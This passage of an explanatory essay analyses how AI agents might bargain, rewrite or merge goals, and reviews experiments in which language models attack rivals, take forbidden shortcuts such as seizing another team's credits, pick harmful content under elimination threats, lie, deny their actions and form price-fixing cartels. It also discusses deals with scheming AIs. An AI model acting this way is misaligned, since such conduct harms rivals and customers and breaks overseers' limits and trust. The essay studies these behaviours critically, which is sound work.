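An agent can also rewrite its goal to get a better deal. Suppose the paperclip maker visibly changes itself so that it has no use for fewer than 59 units. An ordinary maximiser will accept the remaining 41, since it would expect only 40 from fighting. But if the staple maker makes the same change, their demands add up to 118 of the 100 units available, and they fight.

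If neither can see the other's choice before making its own, there is an equilibrium in which each rewrites its goal with probability *q*. Rewriting and not rewriting must then be equally good by the original goal:

59(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 50(1 − *q*) + 41*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.9. Both agents rewrite their goals 81% of the time, and each time the result is war. With a more modest demand of 55, *q* falls to 0.5 and the chance of war to 25%. There are also peaceful equilibria in which only one agent rewrites its goal, but each agent wants to be that one.

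*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online post revised in 2026, describes a more flexible kind of commitment, in which an agent can adopt a program that reads its rival's program before deciding what to demand. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove its rival would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. A rival that knows it can't change this program has no reason to hold out for more than half.

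Timing is still a problem, because an agent may gain by locking in a high demand before its rival has finished preparing. The rival might protect itself by refusing to learn about any commitment until it has made its own, which removes the advantage of moving first, but this is risky because both agents can do it. The post therefore doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and its model leaves out private information and commitments that are only partly believable.

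Threats create a similar incentive. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, to deter blackmailers. But it would have to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining, which is difficult when, for example, a rival won't settle for less than 80%. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a paperclip maker that expects to meet hostile agents could exploit them by making itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

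### Changing a goal more than once

An agent that has changed its goal judges any further change by the new goal, and the result can be disastrous by the old one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by adopting a shared goal, which gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave them with 40 units of each product, and surrender would mean 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then by their shared goal war scores 40 (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40) and surrender scores 50 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0), so they surrender. The paperclip maker has agreed to both changes and ends up opposed to paperclips.

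The agent could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that its original goal would count as a loss. But its allies would have less reason to trust a new goal that depended so heavily on the old one. They would also have to look for hidden mechanisms for restoring the old goal, such as a virus timed to activate after the alliance had served its purpose. The rewritten agent would search for such a virus too, because it would no longer want to change back.

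Competition might eventually push agents with different goals towards nearly the same utility function. Miller and colleagues consider agents that barely get enough resources to survive, all have the same technology, and don't coordinate to limit competition. Each gives a fraction *p* of its utility function to being a good ally or a frightening enemy, and the rest to its original goal. If a slightly higher *p* brings in slightly more resources, agents with a lower *p* die out, and *p* approaches 1 among the survivors.

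The agents may not all converge on the same goal, because the best goal for one agent can depend on what the others value. If aggressive agents get 59 units from passive ones, and everything else is as in the example above, the stable mixture is 90% aggressive and 10% passive. The conclusion also depends on agents having no easier way to win trust. If giving a hostage or using an outside enforcer worked as well, an agent could keep its original goal and still find allies.

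### Merging two agents into one

Agents could go further and combine their goals. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Merging avoids some of this, but the new company has to keep its managers from pursuing their own interests. AIs might avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and assets.

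This would solve the commitment problem, because the paperclip maker would no longer own the factory that would have made it stronger. But what each side gets depends heavily on the shapes of their utility functions.

Let the successor give weight *w* to paperclips and 1 − *w* to staples, and let it use *x* of the 100 units for paperclips. Suppose one unit of steel makes one paperclip or one staple. If both utilities are linear and *w* is 0.4, the successor maximises

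0.4*x* + 0.6(100 − *x*) = 60 − 0.2*x*.

Each paperclip lowers the total, so it makes none. The paperclip maker's 40% weight gets it nothing, and it would rather fight.

If both utilities are logarithmic, the successor maximises

0.4 log *x* + 0.6 log(100 − *x*).

At the best division, moving a little steel from one product to the other makes no difference, so 0.4/*x* = 0.6/(100 − *x*). This gives *x* = 40. (With the log(1 + *x*) of earlier examples, the answer is 39.8.)

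| Utility of both agents | Units for paperclips if *w* is 0.4 | If *w* is 0.5 | If *w* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | Anything from 0 to 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 31 | 50 | 69 |
| Logarithm | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Capped at 10 units | 10 to 90 | 10 to 90 | 10 to 90 |

Productivity can also change what the linear successor makes. If a unit of steel made two paperclips but only one staple, then at *w* = 0.4 it would gain 0.8 utility per unit of steel from paperclips and 0.6 from staples, so it would make only paperclips. The logarithmic successor would still use 40 units of steel for paperclips, because doubling the number of paperclips adds the same amount to its utility however many there are.

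Two linear agents can still merge if they choose the weights on their goals by lottery. A fair lottery gives each agent an even chance of getting all 100 units, for an expected value of 50. Both have to hand over their assets before the draw, or the loser will do better by fighting.

In a later message, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) considered a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each need 60% of the universe. A successor that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. Each AI wants something close to an even chance, but a standard expected-utility maximiser never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above both of them. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to be constrained by the standard theory. That conclusion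 doesn't follow, at least here, if the AIs hold a random draw before the successor starts work, because the successor can then be an ordinary maximiser of whichever goal wins.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's example, two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than the dollar's 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and an expected value of only 1.35, so it would try neither. Both AIs can predict this, so they stay separate.

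### Choosing the weights

Utility functions have no common scale. Multiplying the paperclip maker's utility function by ten doesn't change its choices, but a successor that adds the two functions together will then give paperclips ten times as much weight. *Gains from trade*, an online post, describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, to find a single correct way to weight utility functions. Every method had problems, and the one with the most good properties was "a very silly one".

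Each agent will accept only weights that leave it better off than its alternatives to merging, but many weights can meet that condition. Two agents with log(1 + *x*) utility each need at least 8 units of steel to prefer merging to fighting, so any weight between about 0.09 and 0.91 would satisfy both. They must still bargain over which weight in that range to use, which is the same problem as bargaining over how to divide the steel.

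Merging therefore gives each agent a reason to become stronger before the talks. Suppose two linear agents agree on a lottery over the weights that gives each its fighting value plus half of the 20 units they save. An agent that wins a fight with probability *p* then expects 80*p* + 10 units. If spending 7 units of its own on weapons raises *p* by 0.1, and the two agents' weapons cancel out, each faces these results after paying for any weapons:

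| | Rival doesn't arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't arm | 50 | 42 |
| Agent arms | 51 | 43 |

Each agent does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 43 units instead of 50. Weapons use up 14 of the 20 units that peace saves. Ordinary bargaining creates the same incentive, but a merger fixes the weights permanently, so an agent's strength at the time of the talks matters more. The agents could avoid the waste by fixing the weights early, but whichever agent then grew faster would want to renegotiate, so the early agreement would have to be binding too.

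### Checking what the other agent wants

All of these arrangements fail if the agents can't verify them. Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI as it was being built than to prove what code an existing AI is running, because both original AIs could watch from the start. Agents that couldn't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking the result. Groups of agents might combine in this way until only two blocs were left, and then no third party would remain to check the last merger.

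Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions, and could redesign themselves to make their goals easier to read. An agent's behaviour also gives some evidence of its goals, since pretending to have other goals means passing up things it wants. An AI that expected to meet powerful agents in space might treat life on Earth well because of what this would signal to them about its goals. That would protect people only if the AI thought such a meeting likely and expected those agents to care how it had treated life on Earth.

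*A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists tools for interpreting an AI's internal workings among the abilities that AIs might develop. It also gives the written specification for a jointly trained successor as an example of what they might bargain over. If the successor is a neural network, watching its training may not be enough to confirm its goals, because people who train such networks already find that those networks don't always learn the intended goals.

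### Promises between people and AIs

People might want to make deals with AIs that they mistakenly gave the wrong goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that an early "schemer", an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs built later. Such an AI is in the same position as the staple maker. Newer models will soon overtake it, so it has the most to offer now, but people will have less reason to keep their side of the deal once they have its help.

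Whether an AI believes it will be paid therefore matters as much as the amount, even for a risk-averse AI that would accept a small payment. According to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, AIs are in a very vulnerable position when they judge a promise, because people have so much control over them. Companies routinely test AIs with invented situations, and training can implant false beliefs, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test.

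The online post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is fairly optimistic that an AI could tell whether a company's offer of a deal is real. An AI that does advanced AI research inside a company would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to deceive an AI, so it could look for evidence that would be harder to fake than the deal would be to honour. The post also says that techniques for implanting false beliefs in AIs are improving, and suggests that companies may need to stop some of that research if they want AIs to be able to trust them.

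Even an AI that believed the offer might worry about keeping the payment. It has no legal right to own property, and a company that transferred money to its account could take the money back. Later managers or governments might not honour the agreement. The post therefore favours payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the AI to check. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but it also gives people more reason to break the agreement.

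People have to trust the AI as well, and how much depends on what they are buying:

| What people buy | Can they check it soon? | Which copies of the AI must cooperate | The post's guess at its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the AI has bad goals | Usually | One, once | Medium |
| Useful work | Often not | Possibly many | Medium to high |
| Not attempting a takeover | Mostly not | Nearly all, in high-stakes situations and for a long time | Low to medium |

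If an AI pointed out hidden faults that it had put in some code, people could check them the same day, but good safety research may take years to recognise. To reduce the risk, people could buy a month of the AI's best work and use it to train a replacement, though the AI would want more in return for making itself obsolete.

The opportunity may also be brief. If AIs improve very quickly, a company might go almost directly from having an AI it can control without a deal to having one that wants more than the company can credibly offer. This is the sudden shift in power that Powell's condition describes. A reader of the post objected that AI companies have no authority to negotiate for their governments or for humanity.

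Under Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a company would commit in advance not to lie intentionally between a pair of markers, which it would reserve for statements that it needs an AI to trust. It would filter the markers out of users' messages, publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy, and train its models to recognise the markers. The policy exempts text used in early training, and some security tests if the models in them have learned not to rely on the markers.

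A company may still want to test a model that doesn't know about the policy. The draft would generally forbid the company from making false offers of cooperation to such a model, which rules out some useful experiments. The company would also save the models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later, but the draft makes no firm commitment to do so.

The policy is itself a promise, and a company could fake the evidence that it keeps its promise. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake, and that advanced models could tell the real record from an invented one. Such a record would also give the company more reason not to lie, since later AIs could learn that it had cheated an earlier one. But this protects an AI only while the company values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word.

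## Language models told to gather resources among rivals

Language models are a cheap way to test some of these ideas. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and acts on a prompt, the text it receives at the start of a task. Researchers can write "maximize your own energy" into the prompt, put several models into a simulated economy and record what they do.

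An instruction in a prompt isn't a utility function. The gridworld agents' choices all came from a reward function, but a language model's choices depend on both the prompt and habits from its training. The model may treat the instruction as an ordinary job with ordinary limits, or as a part to play, and it may recognise that it is in a test. The most informative experiments therefore change one thing at a time.

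### My energy or everyone's

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) changed the goal given to five small open models. Each model had a stock of energy and used some to generate text, with larger models using more. Models earned energy by answering exam questions, and those that answered the same question correctly split the reward. A model that ran out of energy shut down until another donated some. Each simulation lasted up to 30 rounds, and the researchers ran every version five times.

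Models told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When the goal was to maximise the total energy of all five models, one of them, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29% of its turns donating, mostly to revive the two largest models. This was probably unwise, because the largest models earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so most of what they were given was lost to the group.

In another version, a model could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times, and only when its goal was its own energy. Sabotage earned the saboteur nothing, so an agent that only wanted more energy had no reason to do it, and its rarity need not reflect restraint. An agent that wanted to be ahead of its rivals would have had a reason, but nobody gave the models that goal.

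Before each round, the models could recommend actions to one another. When the researchers removed this step, the models chose the same question more often, rising from 13 to 21 times per run under the selfish goal and from 9 to 21 under the shared one. Part of the increase may have come from the energy the models saved by not talking, which kept more of them running. Even selfish agents gain by choosing different questions, but the selfish models recommended one question to several rivals while planning to avoid it themselves more often than models with the shared goal did.

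### Two agents and no food

Halving the number of questions made little difference to the smaller models with the selfish goal, and they still survived every round. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested much harsher scarcity. They placed agents on a grid and ran them on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt set no goal. It listed the available actions, including "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and warned that an agent would die if its energy fell below zero.

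In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Waiting used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack after the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
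| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

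The prompt mentioned no downside to attacking. An agent that maximised energy and was indifferent to its neighbour should therefore have attacked every time, like the agent that burned its neighbour's bits in the Bit Universe. Five of the eight models never attacked. These included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, even though Masumori and Ikegami link aggression to larger and stronger models.

Masumori and Ikegami also told models to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisonous zone. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisonous. Masumori and Ikegami take both results as evidence of a survival instinct. But an agent that consistently tried to survive should attack for energy and avoid the poison, and only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave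 energy away, yet refused to cross the poison in two thirds of trials. The models seem to have reacted to each situation separately.

### Staying in the game

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, tested whether a threat of elimination makes models behave worse. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose which memes to post and in which online communities, and earned points for upvotes. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or invented claims about public figures. The prompt included a warning that moderators might remove these. In the survival version, a model had to reach a financial target to stay in the simulation.

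Every model chose harmful memes more often in the survival version, and the average share rose from 43% to 58%. Sakib and colleagues attribute this mainly to the elimination rule, not to the reward or the threatening language. Many models also mentioned the harm less often in the survival version. GPT-5.1 named a harm or risk before every harmful choice in the ordinary version, but before only 43% of harmful choices in the survival version. This measure counts words from a fixed list in the models' output, so it doesn't measure whether they recognised the harm.

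The harmful memes earned less on average, but choosing them can still be a good gamble for an agent whose only goal is to reach a target. Such an agent should gamble more when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead. In a tournament between the ten models, however, those above the median score chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and those below it 37.8%. The models seem to have assumed that shocking content earns more, and to have relied on that assumption more under pressure.

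The models may not have chosen harmful memes to ensure their own survival, either. Three of them recommended harmful memes to a client 9 percentage points more often, on average, than they chose them when investing for themselves.

Competing directly with nine other models didn't clearly lead to more harmful choices. These averaged 46% in the tournament, between the figures for the ordinary and survival versions. But the tournament also reduced the reward when several models posted to the same community, so it didn't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

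Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter models from choosing harmful memes, since the models chose such memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without a removal. This comparison is misleading because the gap could appear even if no model reacted to penalties. A model that nearly always chooses harmful memes has more posts removed, so it contributes more of the rounds that follow a removal.

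### When the permitted route is blocked

The clearest evidence about usefulness comes from a test without direct rivals. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven routine computer jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to keep a service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Each model did every job three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 trials.

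The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of trials. The two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed a good deal:

| Version | Trials in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Prompt stresses that success is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, with an added threat to existence | 1.4% |
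| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Dramatic language didn't affect how often models took the shortcut, but changing what the shortcut could achieve did. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in 17 of 210 trials when it helped with the job and in only one trial when it didn't, so they weren't just drawn to restricted tools. In most of the interpretable cases, the model had tried the official route first.

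When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 trials to 4. If the models had prioritised the job above everything else, the reminder shouldn't have mattered, since it didn't unblock the route.

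Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues see their work as broader than earlier direct tests of instrumental convergence, which often covered only one kind of behaviour or put models under special pressure. He and colleagues (2025) used one of these tests, InstrumentalEval, to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), InstrumentalEval uses scenarios in which a model chooses between benefiting people and benefiting itself. A model that behaves well in such a dramatic choice can still take a neighbour's budget during routine work.

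### Vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, is the closest thing to our two factories. Several models, typically four, each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each model starts with $500, can order stock, set prices, email the others and send them money or goods, and is scored on its own profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version without rivals as a test of whether one model can run the business reliably. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that version. Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200, according to TechFeed.

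*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails from 20 runs of the Arena with 13 models. The instructions were to run a profitable business and, as far as the researchers could check, didn't mention deception or collusion. The researchers used another model and the simulation's records to look for false statements, manipulation, threats and price-fixing, and found at least one of these in 12.6% of emails and in every run.

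About two thirds of the bad emails contained false statements, many of which may have been mistakes. Models made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. Li and colleagues found no clear intention to mislead in any of the 131 false statements that had a summary of the model's reasoning. Price-fixing was rarer, at about 3% of all emails, but more often deliberate.

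They then looked for conditions that made a bad email more likely:

- If the recipient had recently sent the model a bad email, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65. That would raise a 10% chance to about 15%.
- If the model was low on stock, the odds rose by a factor of 1.58. This result is weaker, because the effect shrank and could have been chance when models from other companies classified the emails.
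- Falling revenue had no clear effect, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.
- Bad emails became less common as the year went on.

These are correlations, so a shortage of stock may not itself have caused the bad emails. A model that is short of stock also has more reason to write to its rivals about deliveries and payments, which gives it more chances to get a fact wrong.

### Cartels and one-cent betrayals

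Profit goals can lead to price-fixing even in much simpler markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments in which models with competing profit goals divided a market or kept prices high without an explicit agreement, though often with only two agents and fixed rules. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Oversight reduced collusion, but when an authority figure pressed the sellers for more profit, they colluded sooner and tended to put profit ahead of avoiding detection.

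In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. We would expect an agent that wants to be ahead of its rivals to raise their costs, but an agent that only wants profit also has a reason to, because a rival with higher costs can't cut prices as far.

According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 in a July 2026 contest. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

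Sellers who agree on a price face the commitment problem again, because each can make more by undercutting the others. Suppose that in a simplified market, 300 customers a day all buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes $65. If one charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreed price, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

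But the others can respond the next day. If they would answer a betrayal with a permanent price war that left everyone with no profit, keeping the agreement is worth 65/(1 − γ) to a seller and breaking it is worth 192. The seller should then keep the agreement if γ is above about 0.66, and an agent whose goal is a high balance at the end of the year should have a daily γ far above that. Sol's move therefore made sense only if it expected its rivals to respond slowly or mildly. Sol finished that round first with about $7,400. TechFeed reports about $7,000 for Opus 5 and about $3,200 for Kimi K3. One round isn't enough to show that the betrayal caused the win.

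Models given the same kind of goal behaved quite differently. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than Anthropic's earlier models and also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 then returned to the earlier models' tactics. It lied to a supplier about having a lower quote, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

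The evidence is mixed on whether honesty loses money. Li and colleagues found that a model's performance doesn't predict how often it sends bad emails, and in MemeEconomy the models that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places.

### Goals with a limit

The vending goal has no ceiling, since more money is always better. Shulman and others hoped that agents with limited goals would be safer, so it matters whether language models can stick to such goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this without rivals on two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run, and could see all its earlier moves and scores.

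Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. With two quantities to control, they sometimes did well for a while and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding ever larger amounts to a quantity until it exceeded its target of 100 by almost 11,000. One of the model's last moves earned 325 points for consumption and incurred a penalty of nearly 110,000.

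In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two goals. Each goal had a logarithmic reward, with a penalty for imbalance between them. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run sensibly, then put all 10 units into the same goal at every step until the end. Its last move earned about 1 point and incurred a penalty of 460. Putting the units into the neglected goal would have earned about 6 points and reduced the penalty to 450. Telling the models to balance the goals helped, but they still sometimes failed.

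One of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's explanations for this behaviour is that the models began to copy their own recent moves. This fits better than their comparison to a runaway optimiser such as the paperclip maker, because an agent that maximised its rewards would have done the opposite. A model that repeats its own moves can be just as hard to stop as a maximiser, but it wouldn't necessarily plan around an obstacle. We don't know how common the problem was, since Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave examples but no overall failure rates, and some runs went well throughout.

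The models also harvested a renewable resource that grew back faster when more of it remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, although it had the whole stock to itself. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier work in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a resource they shared. Competition may not explain those failures, because a model that overharvests alone will probably also overharvest when it shares the resource.

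### Do the models have the goals we give them?

An agent with a fixed utility function should respond to changes in the payoffs and ignore changes in wording that don't affect them. This gives us a rough way to compare two explanations of these experiments. One is that the models pursue goals and seek resources and control because, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, these help achieve them. The other is that the models follow their instructions loosely and fill in the rest with patterns from human writing, such as starving people fighting and ruthless traders fixing prices.

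The best evidence for the first explanation is that the models took a permitted shortcut when it was useful but almost never otherwise, and that calling the job critical made no difference. The vending results also fit this explanation. Nobody told the models to form cartels, and Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies is a good example of an agent seeking power because it would bring profit.

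This supports only part of the theory, though. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different final goals, whereas most of these experiments give every model the same goal. *Instrumental Choices* used seven different jobs, but three accounted for 85% of the shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results don't confirm the thesis, and they found no clear sign of strategic planning against users.

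However, GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking after one added sentence that changed no payoff. BioBlue's models made moves that lost them points, and the models in MemeEconomy took risks that earned them less. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that models absorb survival reasoning from human text. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's criticism that apparent self-preservation may come from conflicting instructions rather than from a goal of the model's own. A model told to finish a job may continue after a shutdown notice because it has misjudged which instruction takes priority.

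Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are both capable models and had the same profit goal, but they behaved differently. This also counts against a simple version of the theory, in which the goal in the prompt determines behaviour. What a model does with a profit goal seems to depend heavily on the other values it learned in training. The theory can accommodate this if those values count among the agent's goals, since it doesn't predict that an agent with values opposed to cartels will form them. But this means we can't predict what a model will do from the prompt alone.

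Models may also behave differently because they know nothing is at stake. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the name of market stabilisation. People bluff and betray each other in board games without doing so at work, and a model might make the same distinction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that Opus 5's broken truces and invented supplier bids don't prove it would act the same way in a live business.

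Test awareness can't explain everything, however. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their jobs to look like routine work, and found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts. In ten of those, the model didn't take the shortcut. Models can suspect a test without writing it down, but if the models in the other transcripts thought the jobs were real, some of them took another team's budget while believing that the team existed.
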